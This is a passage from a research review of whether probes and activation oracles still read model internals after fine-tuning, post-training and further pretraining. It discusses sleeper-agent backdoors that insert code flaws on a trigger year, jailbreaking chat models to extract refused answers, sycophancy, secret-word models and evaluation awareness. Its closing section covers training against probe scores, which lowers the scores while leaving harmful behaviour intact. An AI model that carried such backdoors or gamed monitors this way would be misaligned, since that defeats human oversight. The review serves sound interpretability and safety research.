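Thresholds also failed to carry over between datasets. Tsatsos set one that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, but on the base models it caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts. This gap probably exaggerates the difference between the datasets, because he seems to have set the threshold on the same 450 prompts he had used to fit the probe. A probe with thousands of weights can fit so few prompts almost perfectly, which inflates their scores. His threshold must have been stricter than the default, which caught 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts. With an AUC near 0.9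 on new prompts, catching 90% should have required a threshold looser than the default.

Alpman and Altun also found that a threshold set on benign prompts from another dataset caused too many false alarms on XSTest. They recommend choosing the threshold using benign prompts from the setting where the probe will run.

Testing the probe on new data before changing the model also helps. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) checks that its probes of a model's beliefs generalise within the original model before freezing them and scoring them on fine-tuned copies.

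Sometimes a probe fails on a new model because the model behaves differently, which changes the correct answer. Alpman and Altun trained probes to predict sycophancy, meaning whether a model drops its answer to match the user's opinion. The AUC of their logistic probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62 on transfer to another model. The models often disagreed about when to give in on the prompts they shared, and their agreement was only 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Even a probe that predicted the old model's behaviour perfectly would still often be wrong about the new one. The same could happen between a base model and its post-trained version, since post-training is meant to change behaviour.

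### Information that chat models decline to state

Post-training also teaches models to decline certain questions. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, tested whether probes trained on the base model can still recover the answers. They asked two Gemma 2 models and Yi-6B for numbers such as the divorce rate in an occupation or the average IQ in a country. Many of these numbers are ill-defined, so the study measures what a model would answer rather than the true values.

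To build the probes, they gave each base model a neutral sentence, "This document describes", followed by the name of a country, occupation, political leader or invented person. They fitted a linear regression from the activation at the last token to the number the base model gave when asked directly. They then applied the regression unchanged to the chat model's activations and compared the predictions with the numbers the chat model gave when they jailbroke it.

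For many attributes, the base-model probes predicted these numbers about as well as probes fitted on the chat model. They worked best for countries and often failed for political leaders and invented people. In many of those failures, the probes fitted on the chat model also did poorly, so transfer was not the main problem.

The chat models refused to give only some of this information. Gemma 2 9B declined 99.8% of the questions about divorce rates but answered every question about yearly income. Successful transfer for income shows that the representation survived, but it doesn't test whether a probe can get around refusals. Shrivastava and Holtzman report results from the best layer for each attribute, so the correlations are somewhat higher than they would be for a layer chosen in advance.

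It's less clear that the probes recover a stored answer. A model's activation on a country's name presumably contains the country's region and wealth, and a regression could estimate many social statistics from those. In that case, the probe would be computing the number the model refuses to give from general knowledge about countries that survived post-training. Correlation also ignores scale, so a probe could order the countries correctly even if every number it predicts is far too high.

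Shrivastava and Holtzman found that the decoded values relate to the chat model's other answers. They asked jailbroken models to compare pairs of occupations or countries and turned the choices into rankings. In Gemma 2 9B, the rankings of occupations by average IQ and by percentage of women each correlated above 0.7 with the predictions of probes fitted on the chat model.

### Truth, refusal and confidence

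Some directions in a model may persist while others change. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama 3.1 8B base model with its final chat model and with a version trained only with supervised fine-tuning. They computed a truthfulness direction as the difference of means between true and false statements from five datasets, then tested it on a sixth.

The base model's direction classified statements in the chat model about as accurately as the chat model's own direction did. Across six test sets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 percentage points lower to 3.8 points higher, and the results for Mistral 7B were similar. On statements about which country a city is in, the base model's direction was 81% accurate in the base model and 96% in the chat model. Post-training apparently made these statements easier to separate along that direction.

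Refusal looked very different. Du and colleagues computed refusal directions from harmful and harmless prompts, and the base model's had a very low cosine similarity with those of its successors. They then added a direction to the activations on harmless prompts, to cause refusals, or removed it on harmful prompts, to prevent them. The table shows the share of answers that were refusals:

| Model and intervention | No change | Own direction | Base model's direction |
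|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Final chat model, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Fine-tuned only, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Final chat model, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |

They conclude that the refusal direction changes and transfers poorly to successor models. The results for the final chat model fit this conclusion, but adding the base model's direction worked quite well in the model with only supervised fine-tuning. Much of the change therefore seems to have come from the rest of post-training, or from differences between the two training recipes.

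This result may differ from Tsatsos's rotations of 17° to 35° because the two studies chose their directions differently, though both compared harmful with harmless prompts. Tsatsos used the same layer and the same raw text for every model and averaged over the end of the prompt. Du and colleagues searched all layers and token positions for the direction that steered refusal best. If the search picked different layers or positions in the base and chat models, the two directions may represent different things. The experiment measured only the base model's refusal direction's similarity to other directions and its effect on answers, so we don't know whether it still detects harmful requests in the chat model.

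For confidence, the evidence comes from entropy neurons rather than a probe. These neurons make a model's next-token probabilities more or less spread out with little effect on their order. Du and colleagues picked the ten clearest examples in each model's last layer and found that the base and post-trained models mostly had the same ones, with similar weights. Post-training does change how confident models are, so something other than a change in these neurons must explain it. Whether a confidence probe would survive post-training remains open.

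### Between fine-tuned models with the same base

An auditor may also want to move a probe from one fine-tuned model to another. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models with planted backdoors. One model wrote safe code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024.

They built the detector from only two short texts. In both, a user asks "Are you a helpful AI?", and the assistant answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. They subtracted one text's final activation from the other's and projected the activations of new prompts onto the difference. This direction separated prompts that would trigger the backdoor from those that would not, with an AUC of 0.993.

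In the main experiments, the researchers computed a new direction for each model, so those results show that the method for finding a direction works on many models. According to Tsatsos, they also note that the directions generalised well between backdoored models with the same base, even when the hidden goals differed, but not between models with different bases. This would be expected if fine-tuning leaves most directions roughly in place, while nothing makes separately pretrained models use matching ones.

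However, these backdoors were unusually easy to detect. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUC of 0.953, and the Anthropic team suspects this is because of how they inserted the backdoors. Transfer between such models is therefore weak evidence that probes for subtler differences would transfer. On Claude 2 without a backdoor, the method found no separation. This is reassuring, but it also means that nobody could have validated the detector on the original model.

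Probes can move between different bases if something translates the activations first. Alpman and Altun ran 600 unlabelled sentences through two models, centred the activations and looked for the rotation $R$ that best maps those of the old model, $A$, onto those of the new one, $B$:

$$\min_R \|AR - B\|^2, \qquad R \text{ preserving lengths and angles as far as the two widths allow}$$

They then rotated the probe in the same way. Across 30 ordered pairs of chat models, rotated difference-of-means probes for three properties of the input kept 94% to 99.5% of the above-chance AUC of probes fitted on the new model. More flexible maps fit the 600 sentences better but transferred the probes less well, because they distorted the probes' directions.

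*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) instead trains a small translator between each model and a shared space. One set of probes in that space averaged an AUC of 0.966 across four models, compared with 0.963 with separate probes for each model.

Reuse may save less work than these results suggest. To match Alpman and Altun's transferred probe, a new probe needed at most four labelled prompts from the new model on XSTest, and 57 for detecting hard mathematics problems. Alpman and Altun say that retraining is usually better when the original labelled texts are still available, and that transfer is for cases where the texts have been deleted or can't be shared.

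### Readers that answer in words

A probe answers one question chosen in advance. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained a more flexible reader, a copy of a language model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. To insert an activation $v$, they scale it and add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in an early layer:

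$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracle on activations from an ordinary chat model, using about a million examples of tasks such as answering questions about the instructions a model had been given and predicting nearby text. They then applied the oracle unchanged to fine-tuned copies of that model, much as one would apply a frozen probe.

One test used models fine-tuned on invented biographies of 100 people. The fine-tuned model was given only the sentence "My name is" with one of the names, and the oracle was asked about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracles for three open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. Another test used models trained to hint at a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21%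 of cases, and the best earlier method based on internals did so in 4%.

An oracle trained on a model before fine-tuning can detect something that fine-tuning added, though not reliably. Its answers are often wrong but give no indication of uncertainty. Most of the fine-tuning was narrow, and the starting point was already a chat model, so these results don't show that an oracle trained on a base model would still work after full post-training.

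One might expect an oracle trained on the fine-tuned model itself to do better. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite in Qwen3-8B. They fine-tuned copies of the model to give clues to a secret word, using no other data, and compared three kinds of oracle:

| Oracle trained on activations from | Secret word named |
|---|---|
| the original model | 94% |
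| a copy with a different secret word | 71% |
| a copy with the same secret word | 35% |

The original oracle's success rate is far above the 21% that Karvonen and colleagues found. Ordinary conversation made up 90% of their models' training data, which probably left a weaker trace of the secret. All of Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles did worse on models that refused to discuss the secret, and the differences between the oracles were smaller.

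The blind spot may have arisen because the secret word left a trace in nearly every activation the oracle trained on. A constant trace doesn't help answer questions about different texts, so training may have taught the oracle to ignore it. Linear probes could still recover the word inside the oracle when it failed to name it, so the information had survived both the fine-tuning and the transfer.

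Refitting a reader on the successor is therefore not always safer, so it is useful to keep the original reader and compare its answers with the new one's. The wording of the question also needs checking. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to test whether a fine-tuned model takes its situation to be an evaluation or deployment. The paper presents the two options in both orders because an oracle may be biased towards the last one.

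## If the representation survives, why do the answers change?

A model's answer depends on what it represents and on the readout, the later computation that turns a representation into words. Post-training can greatly change the readout while probes for the represented property keep working.

### How training can change the readout alone

Suppose a prompt contains the request "How can I kill a Python process?", followed by "Is this request harmful? Answer:". Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, so the activations at the request's tokens are the same whatever question follows. The model picks its answer from the last-layer activation at the final position, so information about the request can reach the answer only through the positions after the request.

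An attention head at position $t$ adds up information from the positions $j$ up to and including its own:

$$o_t = \sum_{j \le t} a_{tj}\, v_j, \qquad a_{tj} \propto e^{q_t \cdot k_j}$$

The keys $k_j$ and values $v_j$ come from the activations at positions $j$, and the query $q_t$ comes from the activation at $t$. If training changes the query at "Answer:", the head collects different information from the request, even though the request's activations have not changed.

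Training can change a layer's output at "Answer:" much more than at the request's tokens, even though a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Suppose training adds a small matrix $ab^\top$ to a layer's weights. At a position with activation $h$, the layer's output then changes by $a\,(b \cdot h)$. If $b \cdot h$ is 1 at "Answer:" and 0.02 at the request's tokens, the change at the request's tokens is fifty times smaller.

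### Judging who wrote a text

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested whether real post-training does this. He showed German texts to six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and to their post-trained versions, and asked them whether a human or an AI had written each one. The human texts were students' chat messages, segments of local newspaper articles and textbook summaries, each matched with AI-written counterparts. The students never published their messages, so the models can't have memorised them. But Laubrock can't share any of the three sets, so nobody else can rerun this part of the study.

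He scored each answer by its log-odds, $\log P(\text{"AI"}) - \log P(\text{"human"})$, and used AUC to measure how well this score ranked AI texts above human ones. He then converted the AUC to $d'$, the separation between the two groups in standard deviations. A $d'$ of 0 is chance, and a negative value means the model's answers leaned more towards "AI" for human texts than for AI texts.

Probes trained and tested on the same checkpoint, at the final position, reached a median $d'$ of 1.35 on the chats, 2.66 on the articles and 3.70 on the summaries. These correspond to AUCs of about 0.83, 0.97 and 0.996. Classifiers that only counted words did at least as well, so the probes may have detected nothing deeper than vocabulary and style. The models' answers were much worse. The table shows their $d'$ before and after post-training, with the same plain prompt:

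| Model | Chats | Newspaper articles | Textbook summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | +0.48 → −0.34 | +0.01 → −0.49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → +0.07 | +1.64 → +0.68 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | +0.55 → −0.02 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → +0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | +0.07 → −0.07 | +0.43 → −0.04 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.05 → −0.05 | +0.60 → +0.04 | +0.01 → +0.39 |

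On average, $d'$ fell by 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. The individual results are less stable than the average. Laubrock tried three wordings of the prompt, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons got worse with all three. In 23 of the 36 conditions, the model also gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so the change was mostly in a graded preference behind the answers, not in the answers users would see.

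To test whether the representation had changed too, he trained probes on one checkpoint of each pair and applied them to the other. When the probes used activations averaged over the text's own tokens, the average loss was at most 0.15 $d'$ at any depth. Many of these probes had the highest measurable score, which hides small losses. The chats are a better test because their probes scored below that maximum. The largest loss there was 0.16 $d'$.

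At the final position, the average loss grew with depth and reached 0.7 to 1.9 $d'$ in the upper third of the network. Refitting the probes recovered much of this loss, but not always all. In four of the six model families, refitted probes did worse after post-training on at least one set of texts, by up to 0.90. Post-training had therefore rearranged the information at the final position and, in some models, removed part of it.

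### A wrong threshold or a wrong ranking

There is a simpler explanation for many gaps between probes and answers. When a model chooses between two words, its answer depends only on the sign of a margin,

$$m = u \cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final activation and $u$ is the difference between the two words' output weights. The margin can rank the cases well and still have the same sign for all of them.

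In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a Qwen3 chat model with 0.6 billion parameters whether conclusions followed from their premises. The model answered "yes" to all 1,200 questions, although half of the conclusions didn't follow. Yet the margin between its scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887, and a probe reached 0.964. Moving the threshold on that margin raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%. Its base model also had a strong bias towards "yes", so post-training hadn't introduced the problem.

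A bad threshold can't explain Laubrock's negative values, because they require a reversed ranking and the threshold doesn't affect the ranking. Villuri and colleagues saw such reversals when they replaced "yes" and "no" with arbitrary letters. When the options were in one order, the margin of a 4-billion-parameter model had an AUC of 0.03.

A model can also rank texts backwards without reading an authorship feature with the wrong sign. Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper articles and applied them to the chats. The probes ranked the chats backwards, with a median $d'$ of about −0.5 in the Gemma models, so features that mark an AI-written article can evidently mark a human-written chat. Most of the post-trained models treated long words and nouns as signs of AI, but in these chats the students used more long words than the AI did. A fixed idea of what AI writing looks like would produce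 this backwards ranking.

### Model stitching

To find out which weights had changed the answers, Laubrock combined two checkpoints of the same model. In model stitching, the first $\ell$ layers come from checkpoint $A$ and the rest from checkpoint $B$:

$$\text{output} = F^{B}_{\ell+1 \ldots L}\big(F^{A}_{1 \ldots \ell}(x)\big)$$

He combined layers from two checkpoints of the same model, and did this for Apertus and OLMo 2, the only two models with both a clear change and a published checkpoint for each stage of post-training. Both models have 32 layers. On the textbook summaries, the change had come during supervised fine-tuning, so he combined the base model with the checkpoint from that stage. The upper layers can use the activations they receive without any translation because both checkpoints started from the same pretrained weights.

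| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | +0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | Fine-tuned | +0.59 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

If fine-tuning had changed only the last step before the answer, the upper layers would have decided the result. Instead, the lower layers did.

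However, some of the stitched models scored outside the range of the two checkpoints they came from. Apertus with a single fine-tuned layer at the bottom scored +0.73, better than either original. On a control task, judging statements about miscellaneous facts, the stitched models stayed within 0.08 of the range between their two checkpoints. But those judgments were far from chance, where a small disturbance is less likely to reorder the cases. On the chats, using early layers from the base model removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but using early fine-tuned layers didn't produce it. So the early weights can transfer the change to another network, at least for the summaries, but this doesn't prove that the change is computed in those layers.

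*The Convergence Gap* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far each layer's provisional next-token prediction is from the model's final one. Chat models settle on a prediction later than base models, and exchanging MLP layers between the two had the largest effect in the late layers. Inserting the chat models' late MLP layers into base models raised the distance near the end of the network by 0.34 nats, while inserting their early ones changed it by −0.03. This need not contradict the result above, because late layers can determine when a prediction settles while earlier computation determines which texts look AI-written.

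### Activation patching

Stitching locates a change by layer but not by position in the prompt, since the early layers process the question as well as the text. Activation patching can separate the two. Laubrock ran one checkpoint, the donor, on a prompt and stored its activations after a given layer. He then ran the other checkpoint on the same prompt and replaced its activations at selected positions with the donor's. These are the results on the textbook summaries at layer 16:

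| Checkpoint receiving activations | Unpatched | Text replaced | Question and answer cue replaced | Donor alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, base | +0.43 | +0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| Apertus, fine-tuned | −0.04 | −0.11 | +0.41 | +0.43 |
| OLMo 2, base | −0.12 | about the same | −0.61 | −0.50 |
| OLMo 2, fine-tuned | −0.50 | about the same | +0.04 | −0.12 |

By the middle of the network, the difference between the checkpoints was in the activations at positions after the text. But by layer 16 those positions have already taken in information from the text at every lower layer, so the result doesn't rule out a change in the text's representation in an earlier layer. Laubrock repeated the test at 12 layers. In OLMo 2, replacing the text's activations made no difference at any of them. In Apertus, it transferred roughly a fifth to two thirds of the change at most layers up to layer 12, and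 nothing from layer 14 onward.

The Apertus result shows that frozen probes can transfer almost perfectly at the text's tokens even when the activations there have changed in a way that affects the answer. A probe tests only one direction, so the rest of the activation can change without affecting the probe's output.

Stitching at a layer is the same as patching every position at that layer, so the two methods don't provide independent evidence. Loos and Eberle (2026) provide better support in *KV-Cache Patching*. They fine-tuned three chat models on 12 narrow tasks with LoRA, then ran the original models with the keys and values that the fine-tuned versions had computed for the prompt. The original models took on most of the trained habits, such as always answering in German, and dispositions such as sycophancy also transferred substantially. Skills such as extracting records into a data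 format mostly didn't transfer, so they seem to need the fine-tuned weights while the model writes its answer.

The effect came mainly from a few tokens that were identical in every training example, including those of the chat template. This fits the small matrix $ab^\top$ above, since training can easily align $b$ with something that is always present. It may not hold for heavier training, because Loos and Eberle found that models relied less on the prompt's keys and values after full fine-tuning or training at higher learning rates.

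### Changing what attention collects

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) traced one change in readout to attention. Models often drop a correct answer when the user adds "I think the answer is B". In two public post-training pipelines, Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, the final reinforcement-learning stage usually made such hints more effective.

The researchers ran the checkpoints from before and after that stage, giving each the other's attention weights $a_{tj}$ in six middle layers and changing nothing else. The swap moved the effect of the hint 61% to 73% of the way to the other checkpoint's level. In OLMo 2, swapping only the queries moved it 54% to 57% of the way. In Tulu 3, queries, keys and values each accounted for a third to a half. Swaps in random layers outside the relevant circuit moved it less than 30% of the way. However, some earlier controls in Tulu 3 that included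 an important later layer had moved it as much as the main swap.

The attention heads involved already had this role in the base models. Copying their query and output weights from the base model into a chat model barely changed how often it gave in to hints, so the stronger response to hints didn't need new heads. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026) report something similar for instructions in *Patches of Nonlinearity*. Pretrained models can already build compact summaries of a task, and instruction tuning adds the ability to use them to select circuits.

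### When post-training repairs the answers

Laubrock also found a case where post-training improved the readout, this time with public data. He asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. In every base model, a probe at the final position perfectly separated true statements from false ones, which corresponds to a $d'$ of 4.54 for this number of statements.

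Two base models answered far worse, with OLMo 2 scoring 0.80 and Apertus −0.88. Supervised fine-tuning raised these scores to 3.36 and 4.54. Both Gemma 3 models also improved, although their base versions rarely answered with "true" or "false". The Qwen3 and OLMo 3 base models already judged every pair correctly, and OLMo 3 got slightly worse. On affirmative statements about miscellaneous facts, OLMo 2's answers were already close to what a probe could recover, and fine-tuning hardly changed them.

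In the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models, a probe trained on plain statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", ranked negated statements backwards, placing false ones above true ones. It seemed to detect whether the city and country belonged together, regardless of the "not", which suggests what went wrong. After the models were fine-tuned, it ranked the negated statements correctly.

Laubrock traced the repair in four models. In all four, from about the middle of the network onward, it was in the activations at tokens after the statement. In earlier layers, part of it was in the activations at the statement's own tokens. When he patched only the statement-token activations from the fine-tuned model into the OLMo 2 base model at layer 12, the patch produced 82% of the repair. In the other three models, the same kind of patch produced at most 19% to 45%, depending on the model.

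The OLMo 2 result held when the statement came before the question, so it can't depend on the model knowing the task while reading the statement. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. Probe scores at the final position were perfect and did not reveal this change. The change is evidence against the strongest reading of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that post-training leaves the representation of the text unchanged.

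### What sets the direction of the change

To find out why post-training improved one judgment and damaged the other, Laubrock searched the fine-tuning data of OLMo 2 and a sample of Apertus's. He found requests to judge statements as true or false (2,685 of them in OLMo 2's data), but none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. This only suggests an explanation, so he also ran an experiment.

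He fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model with LoRA on 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also got 1,994 authorship judgments of German news texts, with correct or random labels. The table shows the $d'$ of their answers:

| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper articles | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
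| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chats | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 correct examples was enough to make the answers use the information, even on textbook summaries, but it made them worse than chance on the chats. One explanation is that the model had learned signs of AI authorship that hold for news but mislead on chats. Laubrock tested this after seeing the reversal. A probe trained on news in the base model ranks the chats backwards, and the fine-tuned model's answers on individual texts had a rank correlation of 0.68 with that probe, compared with 0.32 for a word-counting classifier trained on the same news. Fine-tuning seems to have connected the answer to a signal that the base model already represented.

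The experiment shows that training data can shift a readout in either direction, but it doesn't explain the original decline. The version without added judgments used about 2% of OLMo 2's fine-tuning conversations, and its answers stayed close to the base model's.

### Where to read a probe

After the model was trained on correct news labels, a refitted probe separated AI from human chats with an AUC of about 0.82, while the model's own answers had an AUC of about 0.34. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model can recognise AI-written chats, depending on which of the two they used. The answer's log-odds are worth checking before calling such a gap hidden knowledge, because in the larger models that Villuri and colleagues tested, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, probes beat the log-odds by only about 0.01 AUC.

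The probe's position also matters. In the same experiment, frozen probes at the text's tokens lost at most 0.02 $d'$, with one exception of 0.15, but probes at the final position lost up to 2.09 in the upper layers. This may help explain why Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests survived post-training so well. His prompts ended with the request, so the last eight tokens, which he averaged over, were part of the text rather than a question about it.

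If a detector has to survive an update, it is therefore safer to probe at the text's own tokens. But a probe there can keep working even when post-training ruins the model's answers. To detect this, an auditor would also have to record the answer's log-odds on the same labelled prompts before and after the update.

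## How long does a probe last as training continues or the model is replaced?

Most of the tests so far compared one checkpoint before a stage of training with one after it. But developers save many checkpoints during training and eventually replace the whole model with one pretrained from scratch. How soon a probe goes out of date depends on how fast the representation changes, which varies a lot between stages of training.

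### During pretraining

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the pretraining of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of each model's middle layer, from step 0 to step 143,000. Each latent had a separate vector for each snapshot, and they used the vector's length to measure how strongly the feature was present.

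Most features began to form around step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through training. Before that, the model was mostly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow one another. A latent's directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. After that, its direction turned slowly, and at the end of training it still clearly resembled the one from just after step 1,000. A probe fitted at step 500 would therefore probably perform close to chance by step 2,000, while one fitted at step 2,000 could last much longer.

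Features also tended to stay once they had formed, and most were present in over 60% of the snapshots. Ge and colleagues sampled early training densely, so only 21 of the 32 snapshots come from step 1,000 or later. A feature that formed at step 1,000 and lasted for 60% of all snapshots was therefore present for nearly all the rest of training. The true figure may be lower, since a crosscoder saves capacity by using one latent for many snapshots.

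Some features formed much later. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000 in the larger model. Induction features, which help the model continue a sequence it has already seen in the text, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. An early snapshot may therefore lack the features that a probe for a complex property would detect.

A feature can also persist but become less important. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different features were the main contributor to the smaller model's choice of a plural verb at different points in training. A probe for one of them could keep working after the model had come to depend mainly on another.

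### Predicting whether the model will succeed

Before a model starts writing, probes can also predict whether it will answer a question correctly. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) tested how long such probes last. They had each pretraining checkpoint answer every question eight times and trained the probe to predict the share of correct answers. To compute the AUC, they counted a question as positive if at least half of its answers were correct.

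Their probe was a small transformer that received activations from every layer of the model. On one OLMo 3 checkpoint, it averaged an AUC of 0.79 over six benchmarks, while a linear probe averaged 0.58. The table shows how the small transformers did on the checkpoint they were trained on and on the last checkpoint.

| Model | Probe trained at step | AUC at that step | AUC at the final checkpoint |
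|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 400,000 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1,400,000 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Apertus 8B | 400,000 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Apertus 8B | 1,194,000 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Apertus 8B | 2,627,000 (final) | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The probe's age made little difference. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, a probe from step 100,000 scored 0.75 at step 656,000, and one from step 600,000 scored 0.76.

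This stability may arise partly because questions that are hard for one checkpoint are usually hard for the next. A probe that mainly detected hard questions would therefore also keep working. Liu and colleagues compared their probe only with methods that use the model itself, so we don't know how well a classifier given only the question's text would do.

One of their tests suggests that question difficulty matters a lot. They added random noise to a checkpoint's weights, which cut its average success rate from 50% to 29%. The probe could still rank the questions, with an AUC of 0.76, but it missed most of the drop in success: its average prediction fell only from 52% to 46%.

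The predictions also became less accurate over normal training. On Apertus, the squared error of the probe trained at step 400,000 rose from 0.080 to 0.138 by the end of training. A probe trained on the final checkpoint had an error of 0.109, so about half of the increase came from the final checkpoint being harder to predict.

How long a probe lasts also depends on its design. Liu and colleagues also tried a LoRA version, which trains small additions to the model's weights to predict success. Its AUC fell from 0.67 at step 200,000 to 0.57 at the end. They attribute the drop to the additions being fitted to one particular set of weights.

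### Reinforcement learning on code

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, found that probes decay much faster under reinforcement learning. Their prompts pair several names with tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for one name's task. A linear probe at the last token has to pick the right task from 25 candidates.

The developers of OLMo 3 7B trained one version of the model on code with GRPO, starting directly from the base model. Over the checkpoints from that training, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the accuracy of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered 0.078 of the 0.150 that the frozen probe lost.

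It is tempting to call the first part rotation and the second part lost information, but the experiment doesn't show that. The probe gives each candidate $k$ a score $s_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$ and picks the highest. If training adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, then

$$s_k \to s_k + w_k \cdot c$$

A shift in the average activation raises some candidates' scores more than others', so the probe can start picking the wrong candidate even though no direction has rotated. (The same shift would not change the AUC of a two-class probe.) The drop of 0.078 may therefore include a shift, a rotation and extra noise along the old directions. Subtracting each checkpoint's average activation before applying the frozen probe would show how much of the drop came from the shift.

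The other 0.072 is just as ambiguous, because the model may have lost the information or may still have it in a form that a linear probe recovers less well. The 0.072 loss is also uncertain. In another analysis of the same training run, Ravulapalli and Chadha found no trend in a refitted probe's accuracy, while the model's own accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.51 with ten pairs in the prompt.

Other models barely changed during reinforcement learning. In OLMo 2 7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that supervised fine-tuning raised a probe's accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953 and cut the model's errors on 400 prompts from 194 to 58. DPO then reduced the errors only to 49, and reinforcement learning to 48, while the probe's accuracy levelled off. The reinforcement-learning checkpoints that Tsatsos measured also had almost the same activations as their base models.

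The starting point may explain the difference. OLMo 2 had already been through supervised fine-tuning, which made the large changes, while the code model went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The position of the probe may also explain it. Ravulapalli and Chadha's probe is at the last token, after the question, where Laubrock's frozen probes lost far more accuracy than at the tokens of the text itself. Tsatsos also measured the similarity of whole activations, which can be high even when one small part has changed. None of these studies separates the explanations. Running the same probe, at both positions, through reinforcement learning with and without supervised fine-tuning first could do so.

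The size of the weight change is probably a poor guide to how long a probe lasts, because Shiromani found that small but well-coordinated changes can have large effects.

### When the model's beliefs change

A frozen probe's score can also fall because the model has changed and the probe is correctly detecting that change. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* describes such a case. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an invented world to give it a hidden behaviour, then used frozen truth probes to test whether the model still separated real people, companies and products from fictional ones.

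The probes' AUC was 0.84 before this training. It fell to 0.65 when the researchers trained the chat model directly on the documents, but only to 0.75 when they trained the base model on them and added the resulting weight change to the chat model. In Llama 3.3 70B, both methods left the AUC at 0.82 or 0.83. How much a probe degrades can therefore depend on how a developer makes an update, even when the training documents are the same.

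However, the directly trained Qwen model had also become worse at telling fiction from reality when asked, giving Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%. Some of the fall in AUC may therefore reflect a change in what the model believes. Refitting the probe with labels for what is real could hide that change, because the new probe would learn whatever still separates real from fictional things, whether or not the model uses it as a sign of truth.

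### Training on the probe's own score

The training considered so far changed the representation as a side effect. A developer can also put the probe's score into the training objective, for example to make a model less harmful. The score can then stop measuring the property the probe was trained to detect, because training can lower the score without changing the model's behaviour.

Suppose a linear probe $z(h) = w \cdot h + b$ is positive for harmful text, and training minimises $\max(0,\, 1 + z(h))$. The smallest change to the activation that brings this loss to zero is

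$$h \to h - \frac{1 + z(h)}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

Training can move the activation along only the probe's direction. If the later layers produce the harmful answer from other directions, the answer stays the same. A successful probe need not lie along a direction the model uses, so training can often change the probe's output without changing the answer.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested how much updating the probe during training helps. The harmfulness experiments used a Llama 3 chat model whose refusals the researchers had removed and a Mistral chat model with no moderation mechanism, and the honesty experiments used Qwen3-14B. The models wrote answers, and training pushed the activations on those answers to the safe side of one or more probes. A KL penalty on ordinary instructions limited other changes.

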